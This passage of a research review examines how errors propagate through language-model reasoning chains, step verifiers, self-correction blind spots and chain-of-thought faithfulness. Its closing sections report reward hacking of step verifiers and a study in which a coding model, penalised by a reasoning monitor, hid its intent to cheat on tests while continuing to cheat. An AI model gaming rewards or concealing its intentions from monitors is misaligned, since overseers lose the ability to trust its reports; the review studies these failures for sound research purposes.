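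Gu and colleagues tested models on each step in two ways, either giving them the correct answers to the earlier steps or having them use their own. When models answered without written reasoning and used their own earlier answers, they got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time. With correct earlier answers, the error rate was only 4.7 points lower, so most failures at the fourth step came from the difficulty of that step rather than from earlier mistakes.

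The increase is surprisingly small. If mistakes are independent, about 30% to 37% of chains should contain one before the fourth step, based on the single-step accuracy of three of the models tested. If each of those mistakes had led to a wrong final answer, about half of the fourth steps would have been wrong. Many did not, perhaps because each question had four options and the right one could still look the most plausible. A chain can therefore end in a correct answer even if an earlier mistake was never repaired.

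### What could reconcile these results

The number of steps left after an error explains part of the disagreement. If each step has a 20% chance of repairing the error, the overall chance of repair is 20% with one step left, 49% with three and 89% with ten. An error in the last step of a four-step solution has almost no chance of repair, while a model that fails in its first attempt at a contest problem may write thousands more tokens in which it could fix the error.

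The type of error probably matters too, because if only time mattered, those failed first attempts should have been nearly harmless. A changed digit is inconsistent with the numbers around it, so a model that rechecks its earlier steps is likely to catch it. A wrong approach that the model itself chose may be consistent throughout. LaBoR also contains only errors that smaller models had trouble recovering from.

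Naturally occurring failures also suggest that some errors are very persistent. If a chain had a constant 20% chance of recovering at each step, it would stay off track for only five steps on average, so most wrong answers would come from recent slips. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* found instead that most wrong attempts went wrong early and then continued for many steps. The two-state model fits this finding better if some slips are permanent. A late slip can survive to the final answer because few steps remain to repair it, but even an early error can survive if nothing prompts the model to recheck it.

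### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model has to notice an error before it can deliberately repair it. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), early studies found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that prompted models could correct themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

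These failures could mean that the models lacked the knowledge to correct the errors, or that they had it but didn't use it. Tsui (2025) tested which was true in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but ended its reply without correcting it when it appeared as the model's own answer.

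He then measured a "blind spot" as

$$B = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own text and in the user's. If it succeeds 28% of the time with its own text and 80% with the user's, for example, the blind spot is 65%. The average over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The test material ranged from trivial questions to competition mathematics.

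Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. The table gives average accuracy after an error in the model's own text.

| Model | No prompt to reconsider | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The models could correct many of these errors but rarely did so unprompted. Tsui traces this to their training examples. In the ordinary instruction data he examined, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Examples written by reasoning models typically contained dozens or more. When he trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 of these examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their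 own text.

However, Tsui added "Wait" only where he had already placed an error. A system that doesn't know where the errors are would also have to interrupt correct steps, and the experiment doesn't show how often a model would then abandon a right answer.

The 64.5% figure also comes from errors that Tsui inserted, not errors the models made. When he showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the others. Presenting a checkpoint as someone else's work should therefore help with some real errors, but probably far fewer than the 64.5% figure suggests. *Cross-Context Review* proposes doing this by reviewing the checkpoint in a separate session.

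### Checks that mostly confirm

Reasoning models check their own work very often. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied four of them on four sets of mathematics problems, using GPT-5 to label each piece of the reasoning. In many cases, about a third of the pieces were comments on the model's own reasoning. In 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's comments, the model rechecked an earlier result, and in most of the others it reconsidered the approach.

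Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that models check too much, and they found more of this self-commentary on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME problems. But if most results are right, even a perfect checker will mostly confirm them. If a third of Qwen3-8B's steps were such comments, the figures would imply roughly one to three corrections per 100 steps. Many of the calculations above assume that a model makes mistakes about that often.

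An experiment that removed some of the checks gives better evidence of waste. The researchers stored earlier rechecks and recorded whether each had found an error. When the model began a new recheck, the system looked up similar cases and told the model to move on if those checks had rarely helped. This saved up to 20.3% of the tokens with about the same accuracy. At least some unproductive checks are therefore predictable, and a model could spend the effort on less familiar steps.

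### Judging a step from its own premises

In the sum with one slip, a step verifier that compared every total with the true one would flag every step from 41 + 9 = 60 onwards, although only that step needs repair. A verifier that checked each step against its inputs would flag only the slip. It could then mark every later result that depends on the 60 as unsafe and keep the others.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, built this procedure, called PARC. For each step, a language model lists the earlier steps that it relies on. The model checks the step's arithmetic by itself and its logic against those premises alone. A program then follows the links between steps and marks any valid step that rests on a wrong one as an inherited error. (They call these "accumulation errors", a different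 use of the word from the one in this report.)

Leaving out the rest of the chain also removes irrelevant text that might distract the verifier. The table shows how often two models correctly labelled each kind of step in wrong GSM8K solutions.

| Verifier and what it reads | Correct steps | New errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
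| GPT-4o, whole chain | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Both models found more errors when they read only the premises, and the improvement was largest for inherited errors. But they also flagged more correct steps as wrong. Llama mislabelled 11% of correct steps, up from 3%, while GPT-4o's rate rose only from about 4% to 6%. The method also depends on finding every premise, since a valid step can look unsupported if one is missing. The larger models found more than 90% of the premises in most tests.

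Mukherjee and colleagues also found that errors GPT-4o had inserted into correct solutions were consistently easier to find than errors a model had made naturally. Given only the premises, GPT-4o averaged 86.7% accuracy on GSM8K solutions with inserted errors and 65.2% on naturally wrong ones. The experiments that insert errors may therefore make recovery look easier than it is in ordinary use.

### How accurate step verifiers are

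ProcessBench is a widely used test of whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPV-Bench, a harder test built from about 2,200 expert-labeled solutions, and compares several verifiers on both. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are accepted. For the "exact step" scores, the verifier must also find the first wrong step in each incorrect solution.

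| Verifier | ProcessBench, any error | ProcessBench, exact step | OPV-Bench, any error | OPV-Bench, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.2 | 80.3 | 75.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 94.1 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 92.9 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| OPV-32B | 93.8 | 76.8 | 83.1 | 74.7 |

On ProcessBench, good general models are almost perfect at detecting whether a solution contains an error, but noticeably worse at locating it. A system needs the exact step to return to the last good checkpoint. Each score is based on a majority vote over eight runs, so a single check would probably be less accurate.

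The solutions in ProcessBench came from models that did not reason at length, and such models tend to make simpler mistakes. OPV-Bench contains subtler errors and a wider range of problems, and the first four verifiers in the table score 17 to 21 points lower at finding any error there than on ProcessBench. Wu, Kong and colleagues report that most open reasoning models accepted too many flawed solutions, and suspect that training on final answers alone is part of the cause. All of these verifiers date from 2025, and current models may well do better.

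OPV-32B, the verifier introduced with OPV-Bench, looks for the first wrong step in a summary of the chain of thought. Another model writes the summary, keeping the steps that support the answer and leaving out dead ends and mistakes that the original model later corrected. OPV-32B's lead on OPV-Bench may be partly due to training on more than 40,000 solutions with the same kind of expert labels as the benchmark. The method also can't stop an error from spreading through the chain, because the chain has to be finished before it can be summarised.

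OPV is useful for finding bad reasoning behind right answers. Wu, Kong and colleagues ran it on 674,000 mathematical examples from a training set whose makers had checked only the final answers. It flagged 53,700 of them, and experts agreed with 88% of the flags in a sample of 50. At that rate, about 7% of the examples contained a faulty step that the answer check had missed.

Verifiers can also score a chain near its beginning. Liao and colleagues had models write the first 512 tokens of 64 chains for each question. A step verifier scored these openings, and the models continued only the best 16. A vote among the 16 finished chains was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. Cutting the openings to 256 tokens made the selection worse, probably because they contained too little reasoning to evaluate.

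### What a check is worth

Suppose a chain has 20 steps and each has a 2% chance of a new error. Without recovery, the chain succeeds $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of the time. If a checker catches 80% of the errors as they happen and the model fixes every error it catches, only 0.4% of steps leave an error behind, and the chain succeeds $0.996^{20}$, or 92%, of the time. If the checker catches only 30%, 1.4% of steps leave an error behind, and the chain succeeds 75% of the time.

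Most alarms can still be false. If the better checker also flags 5% of correct steps, then out of 1,000 steps it flags 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 correct ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms are real. The next table shows the same calculation with the detection rates Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

| Checker | New errors caught | Correct steps flagged | 20-step success if every caught error is fixed | Alarms that are real |
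|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, strong | 80% | 5% | 92% | 25% |
| Invented, weak | 30% | 5% | 75% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain | 61% | 3% | 85% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 75% | 11% | 91% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, whole chain | 48% | 4% | 81% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 55% | 6% | 84% | 16% |

A false alarm does little harm if the model rechecks the step and keeps its correct result, but much more if the model changes it. If the model replaces a correct step with a wrong one after 10% of false alarms, the strong checker raises success to 84% instead of 92%, and the weak one raises it to 68%, barely better than no checker. The strong checker does more harm than good once the model spoils about a third of the correct steps the checker flags, and the weak checker does so at about an eighth.

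Requiring two checkers to agree would greatly reduce false alarms. Two strong checkers whose mistakes were independent would both flag 64% of the errors and only 0.25% of the correct steps, so 84% of the steps they both flagged would be errors. The success rate would be 87% if the model fixed every error that both caught. The benefit would be smaller for two copies of the same model, which are likely to misjudge many of the same steps.

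False alarms also matter more as models improve. If only 0.2% of steps are wrong, only 3% of the strong checker's alarms are real, and the chain would succeed 96% of the time without the checker. The checks would then do more harm than good if the model spoiled more than about 3% of the correct steps that the checker flagged.

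## What forced checkpoints do to the faithfulness of the text

Requiring a model to write its intermediate results makes the text more orderly, but not necessarily more faithful to the model's reasoning. If one of those results is wrong, the error may carry through to the answer or the model may correct it, and a reader may not be able to tell from the text which happened.

| | A reader can tell | A reader cannot tell |
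|---|---|---|
| The error persists | The wrong answer follows from the wrong step | The answer is wrong, but the text gives no sign of the error or its real cause |
| The model repairs the error | The model points out the mistake and redoes the step | Silent correction: the answer is right, but the text doesn't show how the model repaired the error |

People who only need correct answers want the bottom row, while people who need to know how the model reached its answer want the left column. A silent correction misleads the second group even though the answer is correct.

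### One changed number

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models on word problems like this one. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost 5 dollars. How much does he spend in 30 days? He eats 60 yogurts, or 15 sets of four, which cost 75 dollars.

Suppose a researcher changes the written 15 to 16, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue.

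| What the model writes next | Answer (dollars) | Does the error stop? | Does the text account for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 5 = 80 | 80 | No | Yes |
| "That should be 15", then 15 × 5 = 75 | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| 16 × 5 = 75 | 75 | Yes | No |
| 60 yogurts at 1.25 each cost 75 | 75 | Yes | Partly |

If the answer is 80, later steps used the checkpoint. Writing the number down did not limit the error, but the text accurately shows where the answer came from.

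If the model writes 16 × 5 = 75, the error doesn't carry into the total, but the 75 must have come from something other than the 16. Perhaps the model recalculated the total from the question without writing the steps. A reader who trusts the text will misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

Going back to the 60 yogurts is harder to classify. The new line is a valid argument for 75, but the 16 is still on the page and no reason is given for dropping it. Only the open correction includes both a valid argument and a reason for dropping the 16.

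In the transcript that Yee and colleagues print, the model instead added a decimal to the 16, making it 16.5, and answered 82.50. This new answer follows from the text, but it isn't the 80 that the edit should have produced. A researcher who records only whether the answer changed would miss this discrepancy.

One transcript can also contain both a corrected error and an uncorrected one. In another problem, Carmen has 100 dollars, Samantha has 25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has 50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's 125 to 123 in both places where it appeared, and the model calculated 173 for Daisy. It then added 100, 125 and 173 to get 398, restoring Samantha's amount without saying so but keeping the wrong amount for Daisy. The correct total was 400, and the changed number implied 396.

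### How often models correct errors silently

Yee and colleagues ran this kind of test on three models with four sets of word problems. For each model and set, they sampled 300 problems the model had solved correctly and discarded unsuitable edits. Three annotators then read how the model continued after the changed number.

They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or wrote the correct value immediately afterwards, and unfaithful otherwise. A model can redo a calculation without mentioning the mistake, so silent correction, as this report defines it, was at least as common as their unfaithful recoveries. The table shows their results for GSM8K.

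| Model | Number raised by | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from large errors, which are easier to notice. GPT-4 also explained more of its recoveries. Claude 3 Opus gave correct answers 22 points more often, but its unfaithful recoveries rose by 23 points, so its text became a worse guide to the answer.

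The two outcomes can also change separately. With small errors, GPT-4 and Llama 3 had almost the same share of unfaithful recoveries, although GPT-4 recovered more than twice as often. When Yee and colleagues told GPT-4 to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes", it showed more of its repairs on GSM8K, with faithful recoveries rising from 52% to 65%, but its total recoveries rose by only about one percentage point.

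GPT-4 recovered from 79% of the calculation errors that appeared once in GSM8K solutions, but only 26% of those that appeared twice. Requiring a model to restate its running total may therefore make an early mistake harder to correct.

### Later tests and unedited text

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found silent correction in models trained to reason at length. They placed an arithmetic error at the start of each model's reasoning and compared its conclusion with the final answer. In one problem, the error was 3 + 4 = 6. The reasoning ended with 20 dollars, but the model then gave the correct answer of 18.

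Three models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning did this in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected 43% of the errors and silently corrected 20%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it explicitly corrected 82% and silently corrected 11%.

These models write a final response after their reasoning, so they might have solved the problem again in that response. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question, and the pattern remained. But a chain of thought usually repeats the facts of the problem, so a model could probably still solve it again without seeing the question.

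Silent correction was much rarer when nobody had inserted an error. On unedited GSM8K problems, wrong reasoning came before a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. Most of the reasoning was correct, so a fairer measure counts only problems where the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. The four models silently recovered on roughly 5% to 11% of those problems, though these figures come from few examples.

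That comparison misses errors that a model makes and repairs within its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched unedited text for such errors and found them only where the model had probably seen the problem during training and could have remembered the answer.

As in Tsui's experiments, models repair inserted errors more easily than their own, which they may well repeat. Correction rates from edited text are therefore a poor estimate of how often models silently correct their own errors.

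Forced checkpoints matter more when a wrong value comes from outside the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, give the examples of a faulty tool, a retrieved document and another AI agent. They changed one step in correct solutions and recorded how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
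| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors did more damage on harder tasks. Changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K, so the kind of edit can't explain the difference. The answer usually survives errors on easy problems, but the text is a poor account of how the model reached it. The model depends more on the text when problems are hard, which makes the text more informative and its errors more harmful.

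Jia and Mu also show that silent corrections are difficult to count automatically. They had a language model sort 15,336 continuations that didn't end in a wrong answer into silent and open recoveries. Depending on its instructions, the model labelled between 4% and 89% of them silent. Two human annotators, working from a fixed definition, agreed on 97% of a smaller sample. They judged many recoveries to be silent that were originally labelled open.

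### Errors that persist behind confident text

An error that persists may also be hard to detect from the text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell correct solutions from wrong ones using the model's internal states. Given one of each, the probe ranked the correct solution higher 95% of the time. After the first step, the figure was already 79%, compared with 59% for a classifier given only the text.

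The models nevertheless rated their confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the 4.87 for correct ones. Requiring a confidence rating at each checkpoint would therefore probably reveal few of these errors, even though the models' internal states contain information about them.

Yuan and colleagues could not use that information to correct the errors. Phan and colleagues had more success with a related signal, the average difference in internal states between silent corrections and ordinary runs. Adding it to Qwen3-4B's internal states raised accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%. The results may again differ because a model can fix some errors but would repeat others.

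### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

The best evidence that checkpoints can make the text more faithful comes from systems that limit what the model can read. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model divide each question into simpler ones. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and then answers the original question.

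In one version, the model wrote all the sub-questions and answers in a single text. In the other, the model answered each sub-question in a fresh prompt that left out the original question, then used those answers to reach a final answer. The researchers compared both versions with an ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

They ran four tests of faithfulness. Two checked whether the answer changed, one after cutting the reasoning short and the other after inserting a mistake into it. The other two measured how much accuracy fell when the prompt included a potential source of bias, either worked examples whose correct answer was always (A) or a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning. The table gives the results for inserted mistakes and suggested answers.

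| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy lost to the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate prompts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Splitting the reasoning into sub-questions without isolating them improved one measure of faithfulness. It tripled the share of answers that depended on the altered text, and accuracy barely fell. But it worsened another measure, because the model became more vulnerable to a suggestion it didn't mention.

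When the researchers cut the reasoning short, answering sub-questions in separate prompts again made the final answer depend most on the text, with a sensitivity score of 20.5. Answering them in one text scored 11.7, hardly more than the 10.8 for an ordinary chain of thought. The examples with (A) barely separated the three methods, changing the accuracy of each by less than three points.

Separate prompts improved both measures in the table but lowered accuracy by about four points. The model scored 79.7% when it answered directly after seeing worked examples, so with separate prompts it kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from reasoning. Accuracy fell partly because some sub-questions made no sense without the original question.

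The higher sensitivity to inserted mistakes is good evidence that the model uses the text, but it is also a problem for anyone relying on the checkpoints to limit errors. If an inserted mistake changes 33.6% of answers instead of 9.6%, a real mistake of the same kind should also cause more wrong answers.

### Training a model to answer from its text alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, went further by hiding the question from the model when it gave its final answer. The model reads the question and writes a short chain of thought. The system then removes the question, and the model has to answer from what it wrote. Training rewards text that makes the correct answer more likely:

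$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}')$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer after reading its own text, and $\pi'$ is the probability that the untrained model gives to that answer after reading its own text. A separate penalty discourages the model in training from drifting far from its original way of writing, which makes it less likely to develop a private code.

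Before training, Llama 3.1 8B listed all the numbers in a sum and gave a wrong total. Afterwards it added one number at a time, writing 6 + 89 = 95, then 95 + 38 = 133, and so on. Viteri and colleagues compared the trained model with one trained in the same way, except that it could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of 15 numbers | 97.0% | 98.0% |
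| ARC Challenge (school science) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| GSM8K | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MMLU | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question made little difference on three tasks but lowered scores by 6 points on GSM8K and 13 on MMLU. The text on MMLU was limited to 150 tokens and had to include everything from the question needed to answer it, which may explain part of the drop.

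Viteri and colleagues then damaged the text in ways such as deleting words and replacing characters. On ARC Challenge, the model that couldn't see the question lost 25 more points of accuracy than the one that could. The average difference across all five tasks was 9 points. Some difference was inevitable, since a model that can reread the question doesn't have to rely only on the damaged text.

When the researchers changed only digits, however, the model without the question lost just half a point more on average than the other model. Both models already depended heavily on every written digit in the sums, so hiding the question made little difference. For numerical checkpoints, this training may therefore help mainly on tasks where the model would otherwise ignore the numbers it writes.

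As training made Llama's reasoning text on GSM8K more useful to Llama, the text also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and even GPT-2. This suggests that the reasoning was in ordinary language rather than a code only Llama could use.

Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it fully describes the model's computation. A model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a suitable argument for it. The restriction is most convincing on problems that are too hard to solve while reading the question. On an easy problem, a text that only stated the answer would also earn a high reward.

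### Why a restricted route has both effects

Information in a question can normally reach the answer through the written steps or directly, through the model's reading of the question. Using separate prompts or hiding the question blocks some or all of the direct route, so the model has to use what it wrote. A user's suggestion then has less influence unless it appears in the written steps.

The direct route also lets a model correct an error silently. With the question in view, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of the errors that Yee and colleagues introduced into numbers that GSM8K solutions copied from earlier text. It could still read the correct number in that text. A model that receives only "16 sets at 5 dollars each" cannot discover that Terry needs 15 sets, so it will probably answer 80.

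Suppose a model writes a wrong checkpoint in 10 out of 100 problems and would silently correct six of them if it could still see the question. With the question visible, it gets 96 answers right, but the text doesn't support six of those answers. With the question hidden, it gets 90 right, and all 100 answers follow from the text. If a checker fixed eight of the ten errors before the model answered, the model would get 98 right with the question still hidden. Hiding the question makes checking more valuable because a corrected value is certain to reach the next step.

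In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' system, the model sees both the sub-answers and the original question at the final step, so it can still ignore a sub-answer and rely directly on the question. This may also be why the user's suggestion still lowered accuracy by nine points.

### Required values that come after the answer

A developer can require a model to write an intermediate value but can't force the model to use it. If the model has already settled on an answer, it can choose a value that fits. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it worked backwards, writing 0.8 as an intermediate result because that value would lead to 4. A checkpoint requiring this intermediate value would have appeared to be satisfied.

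*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* measures how common such unused steps might be. For each step, its researchers slightly changed the numbers and measured how this affected the probability of the model's final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

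A "decorative" step is one that has little effect on the answer. A score of 0.005 means the step changed the probability of the answer by half a percentage point on average. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored no higher than this, compared with about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super 120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, the kind of result a developer might require as a checkpoint.

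These figures probably overstate how many steps are useless. The test makes the model answer immediately after each step, so it misses any effect the step would have had on later reasoning. In the ten-number sum, changing the third total might barely affect an immediate guess at the answer, even if every later total depended on it. Later steps tended to score higher, as one would expect if the test undervalued early ones.

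The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and the model mostly kept its accuracy. This shows that much of the finished text was unnecessary. But the remaining steps may already have included results that the model derived from the deleted ones.

### Checks that change nothing

The evidence on checking phrases is more direct. In one test, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* altered the numbers in a solution but left a correct self-check after them. If the model used the check, it should have recovered the right answer. In some cases it ignored the check and followed the altered steps to a wrong answer.

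Changing the model's internal states to increase its attention to the check corrected about 51% of these failures in the best setting. The model could therefore use the information in many of the checks it had ignored.

Most of the checks that Long and colleagues studied only confirmed an earlier result, but such checks may still be able to catch mistakes. Long and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, which found that checks written after a model first reached an answer rarely changed it. A developer who requires a line such as "I have verified this result" can't tell from its presence whether the model did any checking. A better test would be to alter the result just before that line and see whether the model detects the change.

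### Rewarding steps for how they look

Developers sometimes train a model with a separate reward for each step, often from a step verifier. The total reward might be

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_i v(s_i)$$

where $v(s_i)$ is the verifier's score for step $i$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the step scores count. If the answer depends on a step, making that step correct can raise both parts of the reward. If the answer doesn't depend on it, the model can rewrite the step to please the verifier without any effect on the answer. Training may then produce better-looking text from the same underlying reasoning.

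Rewards of this kind might even encourage silent correction. If a model writes a wrong value and then openly corrects it, the wrong step stays in the text and may receive a low score. The model can avoid that penalty by leaving the false start out.

There is some evidence that models exploit step scores. In 2024, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues found that a model could earn high rewards from some step verifiers by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. DeepSeek's developers cited the risk of such exploitation as one reason they did not use a step-scoring model to train R1.

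Training can change a model's reasoning text without changing its behaviour, and the clearest example comes from a reward for the whole chain of thought. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on its tests. With enough training, the model stopped revealing the intention but often continued to cheat. Viteri and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Pedro Lobato Ferreira, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov, who found that training on people's preferences can lead models to exploit the reward through their explanations. Lobato Ferreira and colleagues propose measuring what actually influenced the answer and using this to detect unfaithful explanations.

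None of these studies measured whether step rewards made answers depend more or less on individual checkpoints. Researchers could measure this by running the yogurt test before and after training. If step scores rose but answers followed changed values no more often than before, the reward would have improved the text without making the model rely on it more.
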